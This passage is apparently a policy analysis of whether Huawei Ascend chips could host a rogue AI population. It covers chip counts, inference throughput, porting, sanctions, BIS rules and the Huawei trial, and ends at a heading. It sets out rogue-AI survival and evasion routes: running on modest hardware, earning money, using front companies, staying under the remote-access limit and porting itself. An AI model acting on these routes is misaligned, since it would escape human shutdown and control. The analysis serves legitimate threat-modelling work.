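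Eric Xu's remark that Huawei supplies a limited number of customers abroad is hard to reconcile with this record. Xu may have meant cloud customers, or Huawei may have made sales that nobody has reported. Reporters learned about the Egyptian and Malaysian plans from documents and people close to the talks. A sale to a sanctioned government would probably involve fewer people, all with good reason to keep it secret. The lack of confirmed deliveries therefore shows that Huawei's open sales campaign has gone badly, but it is much weaker evidence that no chips have left China secretly.

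### Selling chips and renting them out

Foreign customers can use Huawei's Ascend chips without importing them. In 2025 Huawei had too few 910Cs to export, so it offered foreign customers remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a 910C system in China. In November 2026 a cluster of 950DTs for foreign customers opened in the southern Chinese port of Shantou. According to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), the project cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million, and the machines are next to a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. Foreign users send their data to Shantou and get back only the results.

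Chinese officials and companies use the term "token exports" for selling the output of AI models run in China to customers abroad. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Cheng (2026) writes in *Tokens are China's next goldmine*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, that China uses its own electricity and servers and sells the output, so there is no shipment for another country to tax or block. Liu Xiaoge, a researcher at a State Council research center, recommended token exports as a way to offset the risks of trade friction. Token exports also suit Huawei while chips are scarce, because a cluster in Shantou can serve Chinese customers whenever foreign demand is low.

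The location of the machines determines who can shut down a rogue AI running on them. If Huawei sells chips to a foreign government, that government controls the building and the power supply. If Huawei puts Ascend chips in its own data centers abroad, as it might in Latin America, it can cut off a customer, but the local government has jurisdiction over the site. If the machines are in China, Chinese authorities can order the operator to stop any program on them, whatever the customer's government wants. A foreign haven therefore couldn't protect a rogue AI running in Shantou, which would survive only if China tolerated it or failed to notice it.

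What a rogue AI could do also depends on the type of service. With token exports, the operator runs a model and the customer sends it requests. A rogue AI couldn't move its own weights onto the service, but a program running elsewhere could buy the model's answers and act on them. A customer who rents a cluster to train models usually has more freedom to run its own software. On November 30, Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers, two months after launching it in China. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei designed the service to keep training runs going for 40 days and to recover from failures within 10 minutes. That reliability would also be useful to a company acting as a front for a rogue AI. Again, it matters whether the machines are in China or in one of Huawei's foreign data centers.

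Remote access won't satisfy every government. Malaysia wants its project to keep national data under domestic control, and Egypt was planning for its military, so neither has much use for machines in China. A government that meant to shelter a rogue AI would have even more reason to want its own chips, because Beijing could cut off its remote access.

### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that Huawei wants a foothold abroad. In 2025 it offered foreigners only the 910B and kept the better 910C for Chinese companies. A year later it offered Egypt the 950DT, which ranks above the 910C, so it was willing to make its Chinese customers wait a little longer to make a first foreign sale. Stan argues that completing such a sale would prove that foreigners want the chips and that Huawei can now deliver them.

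But a foothold helps Huawei most where other buyers can see it, as they could with a government data center in Cairo or Kuala Lumpur. A secret sale to a sanctioned state would lack that benefit, and it might scare off more respectable customers or bring American penalties. Huawei's sales campaign is therefore better evidence that it would export chips in general than that it would export them to a haven.

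Foreign interest in Ascends has been weak, but Huawei's failures in the Gulf are a poor guide to demand in sanctioned states. When Huawei offered the UAE and Saudi Arabia a few thousand 910Bs, which were at least a generation behind, the two countries had just struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips. The UAE's lack of interest is therefore unsurprising, but a government under American sanctions has no such alternative.

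The idea that Beijing would supply chips to gain influence has less support. No public evidence shows that Beijing directed Huawei's bid or offered to subsidize it, though news of the bid came within days of Xi's visit to Cairo. In Bloomberg's September report, a person familiar with the Malaysian government's discussions said the government considers the choice purely commercial. Lee describes Chinese technology ties in the Middle East and North Africa as broader than they are deep. Chinese technology companies have made dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, many for surveillance and smart cities, but the largest with a published value is worth only $206 million.

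While Chinese companies are short of chips, exporting them also conflicts with Beijing's goal of technological self-sufficiency. Mishel Kondi, another C4ADS analyst, told Tom's Hardware that China's drive for self-sufficiency goes back at least to 2015, before the American chip controls. Token exports may let Beijing gain some of the same influence as chip exports while keeping the hardware at home. Beijing would have a strong reason to send chips only if a partner insisted on having its own machines and mattered enough to China to get them.

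The record partly supports the premise about older chips. In July 2025, Huawei thought the 910C was too scarce to export. Fourteen months later, Malaysia was considering it for a national project, while the newer 950 was still in limited production. If this pattern continues, Huawei might offer 950s more freely once it is making the 960 in large numbers.

However, Chinese customers still want the 910C. Digital Today reported in 2026 that Shenzhen had fully booked a smaller first phase and then opened a cluster of 10,000 of the chips, which about 50 institutions had joined. Huawei says that customers have deployed more than 1,000 910C supernodes (large groups of linked chips), according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, like CloudMatrix 384, that is almost 400,000 chips. At that size, 34 supernodes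 would reach METR's threshold.

New restrictions give the owners of these chips another reason not to sell them. ServerNews reports bans on shipping Nvidia's H200 to China and on Chinese companies' remote use of AI accelerators. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the ban on remote use to hurt China's AI industry in the short term. Companies that lose access to Nvidia chips abroad will need more computing power at home, so they will probably keep their 910Cs running after newer Ascends arrive.

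## How many Chinese chips a rogue AI population would need

The two views of Chinese supply differ partly on how many chips a haven would need, which depends on what the rogue AI is doing. One copy of a leading open model can run on 16 Ascends. METR's threshold for a large population comes to about 17,000. Training a stronger model could take even more chips running together for months.

### Converting the threshold into Ascends

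Epoch AI estimates that the average Ascend made in 2026 equals about 0.59 of an H100. METR's 10,000 H100-equivalents are therefore about 17,000 average Ascends, a little over 1 percent of the year's Ascend output.

A haven that bought older chips would need more of them. In 2025 Huawei was offering foreign buyers a few thousand 910Bs, which are roughly half as powerful as 910Cs. A 910B also has half the memory. The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025), which describes software for running models on Ascends, tests the same DeepSeek model on either sixteen 910Bs or eight 910Cs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers, reports measurements implying that a 910C can do about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 76 percent as many as an H100. If a 910B can do half of that, an export of 3,000 comes to about 1,100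 H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of METR's threshold.

These conversions account only for arithmetic speed, but decode depends more on memory speed. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. The table shows how many Ascends would match 10,000 H100s on each measure. The figures for the 910B assume it has half the arithmetic speed and half the memory speed of a 910C.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips to match the arithmetic | Chips to match the memory speed |
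|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 0.38 | 26,000 | 21,000 |
| 910C | 0.76 | 13,000 | 10,500 |
| 950PR | 0.5 | 20,000 | 21,000 |
| 950DT | 0.5 | 20,000 | 8,400 |
| Average for 2026 | 0.59 | 17,000 | 13,000 |

### Running one large model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest models that anyone can download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported its release in November. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as Kimi K3, which came out in July. The example here uses Kimi K3's figures because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes that model in more detail.

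Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many smaller networks, or experts, at a time. For each token, 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its parameters are active.

The first question for a host is whether the model fits in memory. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Thirteen chips with 128 gigabytes each would just hold it. Sixteen would leave about 490 gigabytes for working memory, where the model keeps track of the text it has processed and generated so far in each task. Huawei puts eight 910Cs in a server, so 16 chips would fill two servers.

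Memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed. To produce one token, the chips must read the 104 billion active parameters, which take up 52 gigabytes. Sixteen 950PRs can together read 25.6 terabytes a second, so for a single task:

25.6 terabytes per second ÷ 52 gigabytes per token ≈ 490 tokens per second

Sixteen 910Cs have twice the bandwidth, so their limit is about 980.

Running a single task this way wastes most of the hardware. Chips can read a parameter once and use it for many tasks, so operators run tasks in batches. But with 100 tasks in progress, each needs its own selection of experts, so the chips have to read most of the model at every step. If they read all of it, plus 4 gigabytes of working memory per task, the total is about 1.96 terabytes per step. Sixteen 950PRs could manage 13 steps a second. At one token per task per step, they would produce 1,300 tokens a second, well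 above the limit for one task.

The number of tasks that 3,000 chips could run then depends on a few more assumptions:

- A copy of the model takes up 16 chips, or 32 if they are 910Bs, which have only 64 gigabytes each.
- Each copy handles 100 tasks at once. The 4 gigabytes per task is a guess, since working memory grows with the amount of text.
- Three-eighths of the chips only read input, as in Huawei's own test.
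- The other chips generate output at half the speed that their memory bandwidth allows.
- Nothing breaks.

| 3,000 chips of this type | Copies generating output | Tasks at once | Tokens per second for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 117 | 11,700 | 6.5 |
| 910C | 117 | 11,700 | 13 |
| 910B | 58 | 5,800 | 13 |

At 6.5 tokens a second, a task that needs 100,000 tokens of output takes a little over four hours. That would annoy a person waiting at a screen but would be workable for an agent running day and night. On the same assumptions, a cluster at METR's threshold could run between 50,000 and 80,000 tasks at once.

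Model size changes these numbers a lot. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, according to Nvidia. At four bits it would fit on two 128-gigabyte chips with room to spare, so 3,000 chips could hold 1,500 copies. A rogue AI that escaped from a leading American company might be larger than Kimi K3, but those companies don't generally publish their models' sizes.

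### Real throughput

Zuo and colleagues measured what 910Cs achieve with well-tuned software. They ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, on 256 chips of a CloudMatrix 384. They used 96 chips to read input and 160 to generate output. Each of the 160 output chips served 96 requests at once at about 20 tokens a second per request, for a total of 1,943 tokens a second per chip.

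A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so generating 1,943 tokens a second takes about 144 trillion operations a second, or 10 percent of the 910C's advertised speed. Reading input was more efficient, using about 28 percent of that speed.

The limit for a single request is even less realistic on a large system. The 160 chips have enough combined memory bandwidth to produce almost 14,000 tokens a second for one request. In the fastest configuration Zuo and colleagues tested, each request got about 67 tokens a second. The system was serving more than 1,000 requests at once, the chips held duplicates of some parameters, and they had to exchange results at every layer of the model.

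Nvidia's chips also fall short of their advertised performance. Zuo and colleagues cite 2,172 tokens a second for an H100 running the same model, which uses only about 8 percent of the chip's advertised computing power. The 910C produced 89 percent as many tokens as the H100, although it has only 76 percent of the H100's advertised computing power. Measuring in H100-equivalents may therefore slightly understate the 910C's performance when its software works well.

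Huawei was testing its own product, however, and some of its numbers are partly hypothetical. The output rate assumes that a method for guessing the next token in advance succeeds 70 percent of the time. The paper's abstract gives an input rate of 6,688 tokens a second per chip, which assumes that work is divided perfectly evenly among the model's experts, but the measured rate was 5,655.

The requests were also short, at about 4,000 tokens. An agent partway through a long project might have 100,000 tokens in context, which takes about 24 times as much working memory. Each chip could then serve about four tasks instead of 96. At that rate, 3,000 910Cs, with three-eighths of them reading input, could run about 7,500 tasks on DeepSeek-R1. That is the same order of magnitude as the estimate for Kimi K3.

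### Moving a model from Nvidia chips to Ascends

Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, came out in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it far less mature. Zuo and colleagues write that CANN's adapters make moving existing work to Ascend chips "almost friction-free".

In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026), a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, reports many problems running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 processors. Yu had to make 12 patches to vLLM-Ascend, the Ascend version of a popular program for running models, and turn off several features that would have made it faster but gave wrong results or crashed. Under sustained load, hardware faults repeatedly crashed the program, so a second program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it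 when necessary. Total throughput peaked at about four streams of requests and had collapsed by six.

Yu concludes that engineering costs more than the hardware. But both models eventually ran correctly, and Yu chose them partly because they strain the weakest parts of Huawei's software. Yu expects later releases to fix several of the defects.

Better software can get much more output from the same chips. The *xLLM Technical Report* found that its software ran DeepSeek-R1 on 910Bs 12 times as fast as vLLM-Ascend did. At that ratio, a haven using vLLM-Ascend could need 3,000 chips to match the output of 250 running xLLM.

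Someone else may already have adapted a popular open-weight model to run on Chinese chips. SGLang, another program for running models, comes with ready-made settings for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight or 16 Ascend cards. The South China Morning Post reports that Huawei says its whole line of Ascend supernodes can run DeepSeek V4. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the test environment for Kimi K3 included chips from companies other than Nvidia, but doesn't name them.

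An escaped proprietary model would have none of this help. Its developer would have had no reason to adapt it to Ascends, and it might use operations that CANN handles badly or not at all. The obstacle is therefore greatest for the models that outsiders know least about, which may also be the most capable.

The newest Ascend chips should make it easier to port software written for Nvidia chips. Epoch AI notes that earlier Ascends required a programming style incompatible with that software, while the 950 has hardware support for the style CUDA uses. A haven with secondhand 910Bs or 910Cs wouldn't benefit from this.

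### Whether AI agents could do the porting

Porting is a long software project whose results are fairly easy to check, and METR found that the agents of early 2026 were good at such projects. Yu recommends comparing the model's output on the new chips, layer by layer, with that of a trusted version. An agent could repeat this tedious comparison thousands of times. Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3 can work through long engineering sessions with little supervision, including developing compilers and optimizing low-level GPU code. Porting requires similar skills, but this is a developer's description of its own product, and it doesn't mention Ascends.

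The hardware faults would be harder for an agent to fix. Yu could rarely work out the cause of a failure from the logs, and an agent would see the same cryptic error codes. It might get further by reading the underlying source code, since Huawei has made many parts of CANN open source.

A rogue AI would also have to run somewhere else while it adapted itself to Ascends. It could rent Nvidia chips in another country, or use an open-weight model that already runs on Ascends to help with the work. Running a half-finished port of itself would be risky because some of the bugs Yu found corrupted the model's output without causing a crash. An AI damaged this way might not notice that its reasoning had become worse.

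With AI agents available to help, porting would probably only delay a rogue AI, at least for running a model. The delay could still matter if other governments were trying to shut down the AI's remaining copies elsewhere in the meantime.

### Power, repairs and people

Chips need a building that can power and cool them. Suppose each Ascend needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. A cluster of 3,000 would then need 4.5 megawatts, and one of 17,000 about 25 megawatts. A national grid can supply either, so power is unlikely to stop a government that wants to host a rogue AI, though it could be a serious problem in a country with frequent blackouts.

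Chips also fail. If 10 percent failed every year and nobody could replace them, a cluster of 3,000 would shrink to about 2,000 after four years. Network parts are another weak point. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's large systems need many optical modules, and that linking so many chips makes failures more frequent. A host that couldn't order spare parts from Huawei would have to take them from broken machines, and the cluster would shrink faster.

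A population of copies can tolerate chip failures quite well, because only the copy running on the failed chip stops. But a rogue AI without robots needs people to replace the chips. The government could provide technicians in a deliberate haven. A rogue AI hiding in someone else's data center would depend on staff who didn't know what they were maintaining.

### Surviving, growing and training a stronger model

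A rogue AI needs very little hardware to survive. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) reports that a local machine with ordinary processors and GPUs ran Kimi-K2, a trillion-parameter model, at 22.4 tokens a second for a single request. That is enough for one agent to write emails, move money and look for a better place to run. A copy of the weights can also be stored on a disk, using no chips, until someone runs it again. Export controls can't prevent survival on this scale, whether the chips are American or Chinese.

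A rogue AI population would need money to grow. Huawei was quoting $37,000 for a 950DT in China, so 16 chips would cost about $590,000. If a copy of Kimi K3 ran 100 tasks at once, each task would have to earn about $16 a day, after electricity and other costs, to pay for another 16 chips within a year. The blog-writing agent reportedly made $200 in a week, which is almost twice that rate.

But thousands of agents couldn't all earn as much as the first, because they would compete for the same readers and customers. A buyer in a sanctioned state would probably also pay more than the Chinese price. Growth also takes a steady supply of chips, so Chinese exports matter more for growth than for survival. A government that already had 3,000 Ascends could let a rogue AI skip the slow early stage and run thousands of tasks right away.

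Training a stronger model is much more demanding. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. If Kimi K3's developers used 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, a single training run took:

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, working at 30 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, could repeat Kimi K3's training run in about 73 days. A cluster of 3,000 910Bs would take about 21 months. These estimates cover one successful run and leave out experiments, failed attempts and the further training that makes a model a good agent. The run would also only produce another Kimi K3. Epoch AI says that frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips.

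Reliability is a bigger problem in training than in running copies, because all the chips work on one job and a single fault can interrupt it. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The South China Morning Post reports that the leading Chinese models still depend on American chips for training. This may be changing, since Huawei now sells access to 950 clusters that it says can sustain a training run for 40 days. But a haven would have to match that reliability without Huawei's staff, or persuade Huawei to send them.

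A rogue AI could improve with less compute by further training an existing open-weight model in a skill the AI needed. The haven could also wait for others to train a better model. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro in November, and both are free to download.

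## Whether US law and sanctions deter Chinese sellers

The US government says that almost anyone who sells a Huawei Ascend chip is probably breaking American law, even if the buyer and seller are both Chinese and the chip never leaves China. But Huawei expects to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, so the law isn't stopping sales inside China. It might still stop a sale to a haven, if US penalties could hurt the seller and the seller thinks the US government would find out.

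### How Washington claims authority over a Chinese chip

American export controls apply to goods wherever they go. If a company in Dubai buys an Nvidia chip and resells it to Iran, the resale is subject to US law even though no American takes part. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls.

An Ascend isn't American, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign companies design with American software or technology, or make with equipment derived from it. The finished product doesn't have to contain a single American part. According to BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), advanced Chinese AI chips probably qualify on one of these grounds or both. The rest of the argument goes in steps:

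1. Huawei sends its design to a factory such as SMIC's. The chip is powerful enough to belong to a class of controlled chips called 3A090, so sending the design files requires a US license.
2. The factory sends the finished chips back to Huawei, which also requires a license.
3. Huawei has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since 2019. The involvement of certain listed companies is a further reason for a transaction to need a license.
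4. If nobody obtained these licenses, the chip is the product of a violation.
5. General Prohibition 10, a rule in the US export regulations, forbids anyone to sell, finance, transport, store, use or service goods that they know are connected with a violation.

Under this rule, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, explains that BIS put the industry on notice by publishing its suspicions, so a company can no longer claim it didn't know. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, traces the method to 2022, when BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of US rules. The list made anyone who serviced those planes liable.

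The aircraft list had some effect because planes on international routes need fuel and repairs at foreign airports, where companies have reason to fear American penalties. BIS claimed that it had effectively grounded the planes for international flights. A rack of Ascends doesn't have to leave Iran, though it does need spare parts and software updates. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials count updates that support the chip as servicing it. But the most likely supplier of both parts and updates is Huawei, which by BIS's reasoning has probably already been violating US rules with every Ascend it makes.

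A sale to Russia would break a second rule. In February 2022 the United States banned exports to Russia of chips that anyone had made with American equipment or intellectual property (Urusov 2023, *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*). So US law distinguishes between a Chinese company that buys Ascends for its own data center and one that ships them to Moscow, but it treats both as probable violations.

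### The May 2025 guidance and its softened wording

In its guidance of May 13, 2025, BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and warned of penalties including prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. The only activity it exempted was obtaining a chip solely to test or analyze it. The Ascend 950 came later and isn't on the list, but BIS called the list illustrative, and the 950 is powerful enough that the same presumption should apply.

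In its first public statement, the Commerce Department went further than the guidance and said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within about a week, the department had replaced this with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, according to The Japan Times. Beijing had complained that the original statement undermined the trade talks the two countries had just held in Geneva.

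MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025) quotes a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce who said that the new wording left the guideline's "discriminatory nature" unchanged. The ministry then threatened legal action against anyone who enforced the American restrictions on Huawei's chips, according to *Tensions flare between the US and China over Huawei's AI chips*. A Chinese bank or shipping company that refused an Ascend deal because of the guidance could therefore face legal action in China.

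The ministry was right that the change of wording made little legal difference. Three months later, BIS officials were telling companies that they read the guidance broadly, and that even supplying a part for someone else to install in an Ascend server could bring a penalty. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this unclear, since the supplier doesn't itself use or service the chip.

The guidance still stood in September 2026, when Malaysia was considering the 910C. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) points out that no government had yet tested it by openly refusing to comply. In November BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, on which much of the guidance depends.

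Chinese companies have installed hundreds of thousands of Ascends in the meantime, so the guidance evidently doesn't deter them. It probably does more to deter foreign buyers that also want Nvidia chips and need Washington's goodwill to get them. Governments that already can't buy American chips don't have that reason to avoid Ascends, so the guidance may leave Huawei with a larger share of sanctioned customers.

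### What sellers could still lose

Ordinary US sanctions restrict what Americans may do. Secondary sanctions penalize foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned state. They force a company in China to choose between a customer in Russia or Iran and its access to American technology, American buyers or the dollar.

The best-known threat of this kind against a Chinese chipmaker came in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Gina Raimondo, then US secretary of commerce, threatened to essentially shut down SMIC if it sent chips to Russia. The threat was plausible because SMIC depended on foreign machines and on foreign companies to maintain them. Urusov noted that the US could also extend its restrictions to SMIC's older manufacturing processes, which the controls on advanced chips did not cover. Urusov thought other Chinese firms would probably comply with the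 sanctions on Russia because they had seen Huawei lose key technologies and much of its market.

That forecast dates from July 2023, when a Chinese executive looking at Huawei saw a company crippled by sanctions. The example is weaker now, because Huawei has become the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia and can't fill all its orders. It hasn't been able to sell equipment to American carriers for years, and Canada and Britain have also blacklisted it, but *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) describes a robust business elsewhere. In *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026), Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says Huawei weathered years of sanctions and still managed to grow "remarkably".

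The threat against SMIC is also harder to believe than it was. SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's Ascends, which by BIS's reasoning probably violates US export rules, yet SMIC is still in business. But Washington might react much more strongly to a sale that equipped a rogue AI than to one that equipped Alibaba. If SMIC feared that reaction, it could in theory press Huawei to be careful about its customers, since Huawei can't make Ascends without SMIC.

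US sanctions could still hurt Huawei, which sells phones and network equipment in many countries and wants to build a cloud business abroad. The US Treasury can go further than BIS by freezing a company's dollar assets and penalizing foreign banks that serve it, which would make Huawei's foreign business much harder to run. Selling 20,000 950DTs, enough to reach METR's threshold for a large rogue population, would bring in about $740 million at the price Huawei was quoting in September, or about 6 percent of the revenue it expects from AI chips in 2026. If Huawei cared only about profit and expected to be caught and punished severely, it would probably turn down the sale.

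Chinese banks are more exposed to US sanctions than Huawei is. A large bank needs accounts at American banks to handle payments in dollars. Executive Order 14114, which Joe Biden signed in December 2023, let the Treasury close those accounts to foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Even if a bank charged 1 percent to process the whole $740 million, it would earn only $7.4 million, and no major bank would risk its dollar business for that. But the buyer could pay in yuan through a small bank with no American accounts, or pay in oil. Secondary sanctions on banks probably make such a sale slower and more expensive without preventing it.

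Small traders have the least to lose from sanctions. If the US blacklists a two-person trading company with a rented office in Hong Kong, its owners can register another. Small traders couldn't easily obtain 20,000 new Ascend chips while Huawei is rationing them, but they might well find 16, which is enough to run a large open model.

### The Huawei trial

A Brooklyn jury recently convicted Huawei in a trial over whether it defied US sanctions. The case began in 2018 and drew international attention that year when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the United States' request. The trial started in September 2026 and lasted more than two months, and prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses, according to *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (Freifeld, 2026).

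The Iranian part of the case concerned Skycom, a Hong Kong company through which Huawei did business in Iran. Al-Monitor's *What's at stake for Huawei after US conviction* (2026) describes Skycom as a Huawei subsidiary. Prosecutors accused Huawei of falsely telling banks, the media and the US government that it didn't assist the Iranian government or its security services. They said it had enabled an Iranian intelligence entity called Zaeim to monitor and censor internet use, and had provided cameras for watching protests. The case also covered Huawei's business in North Korea.

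The other part of the case concerned technology theft. Huawei allegedly sold routers containing source code copied from the American company Cisco, and a worker allegedly removed a piece of a T-Mobile testing robot from a laboratory to photograph and measure it (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*).

On November 24, 2026, the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts. The convictions included:

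- bank fraud and wire fraud
- sanctions violations
- conspiracy to launder money
- conspiracy to steal trade secrets

The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge. A racketeering conviction would have meant that the company had operated as a criminal enterprise. The jury also convicted three subsidiaries: Huawei Device in China, and Futurewei and Huawei Device USA in the United States. No individuals were on trial.

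Huawei could have to pay billions of dollars when the court sentences it in September 2027. Its lawyers plan to appeal. They argued that prosecutors had invented a grand conspiracy out of isolated wrongdoing by a few of Huawei's more than 200,000 employees, and said the two acquittals vindicated the company's "good-faith compliance culture".

### What the verdict suggests about AI chips

Unless an appeal overturns it, the verdict is good evidence that Huawei has been willing to do business in sanctioned states and lie about it. Huawei also had more to lose then, because the case began before the 2019 blacklisting, when it could still buy American chips and software freely. If the risk of losing that access didn't stop the Iranian business, the threat of further penalties may not stop another sale.

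Nothing reported from the trial concerned AI chips, and the verdict doesn't show what Huawei would do with them. Huawei had plenty of network equipment to sell, and Iran was a large market for it. But Ascend chips are so scarce in China that Huawei would need a motive other than money to send them to Iran.

Huawei's deception of its banks suggests that sanctions had some effect, because it wouldn't have needed to mislead banks that didn't care about its Iranian business. Sanctions made that business harder to conduct and gave prosecutors grounds to charge Huawei, but they didn't prevent it. A seller who learned from the case might avoid banks with American connections, which would leave fewer records for investigators.

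Criminal law is also slow. Huawei's sentence will come about nine years after the case began. If a government bought Ascend chips in 2027 and used them to shelter a rogue AI, the chips could wear out before a court punished the company that sold them. A heavy fine could still deter a seller who looks that far ahead, but the United States would have trouble collecting billions of dollars from a company whose main assets are in China. Washington has quicker tools that don't require a trial, including new blacklistings and Treasury sanctions.

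Whether Washington would use those tools depends partly on its relations with Beijing. Washington softened its 2025 statement soon after the Geneva talks, which suggests that diplomacy affects at least how strongly it words its threats. Al-Monitor notes that the Huawei verdict has not yet caused a major rift, so the two governments can apparently tolerate some enforcement. Sanctions severe enough to threaten Huawei's survival would strain relations much more.

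### The November 2026 rule

The newest US controls deal mainly with renting chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers that were already providing such services have 90 days to get a license. Recommendation systems run by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

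BIS defines a significant amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score in these units is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is:

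12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A front company for a rogue AI could stay under this limit and still run thousands of tasks. It could also register in a country that isn't under an embargo, or rent from several unconnected data centers, because the limit applies to each data center or linked group. BIS requires data centers to check who owns their customers, which might expose a careless front company. But the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, not to catch rogue AI.

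The new license requirement for Malaysia is part of the same rule and also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies' own projects in these countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter licensing and blacklisting of the people involved. Washington could threaten a negligent haven with similar penalties, but they would have little effect on a government that already has almost no trade with the United States.

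The text of the rule appears to cover Ascends. It applies to chips in class 3A090, except for HBM, and to computers that contain them. BIS presumes that Ascends belong to that class and are subject to US jurisdiction, so Huawei would seem to need an American license to ship them to Malaysia. This is an inference from the rule and the 2025 guidance, and BIS hasn't stated it. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) mentions only American technology. BIS already regards Huawei's sales as probable violations, so in practice the rule adds little pressure on the company.

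Another part of the rule could matter more for Chinese supply. BIS narrowed the ways chip factories can show that an order from a designer in a restricted country doesn't need a license. This should make it harder for Huawei to get dies from a foreign factory again, as it did from TSMC. That would limit the number of Ascends even if sellers aren't deterred, though it can't remove the millions of dies Huawei has already used.

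### Whether Beijing would have to approve a sale

China also has its own Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, which lets the government require licenses for goods with both civilian and military uses and impose temporary controls on goods that aren't yet on its list. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce announced that it would add 40 AI, biotechnology and solar power products to a list of goods that exporters must register before shipping, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

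It is unclear whether the 40 products include AI chips, or whether an Ascend already needs an export license on other grounds. Registration is also weaker than licensing, because it gives the government a record of the shipment but may not require the exporter to get permission.

If Ascends require a license, Beijing would have to approve any legal sale to a haven. Other governments would then know to press Beijing, and could hold it responsible for the sale. If no license is required, Huawei could sell on its own initiative, and Beijing could deny any part in the deal. Even then, Huawei would be unlikely to send thousands of chips to Russia or Iran against the government's wishes, because it depends heavily on official support at home.

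China's chip shortage gives Beijing a reason unrelated to rogue AI to control these exports. A licensing rule would also cover traders who buy chips in China and resell them abroad, but customs officers would have to find the shipments to enforce it, and they would be more likely to notice 20,000 chips than 16.

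## Russia and Iran as buyers and hosts

On May 20, 2026, while President Vladimir Putin was visiting China, German Gref, the chief executive of Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, told state television that he hoped to run the bank's AI model, GigaChat, on Chinese chips. He didn't say which chips the bank was trying to buy, as Bryanski reported for Reuters. Sberbank is the clearest example of a buyer that can't legally get American chips and has publicly said it wants Chinese ones. But nobody has publicly confirmed that Huawei has delivered an Ascend chip to Sberbank or anyone else in Russia.

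### Sberbank's place in the queue

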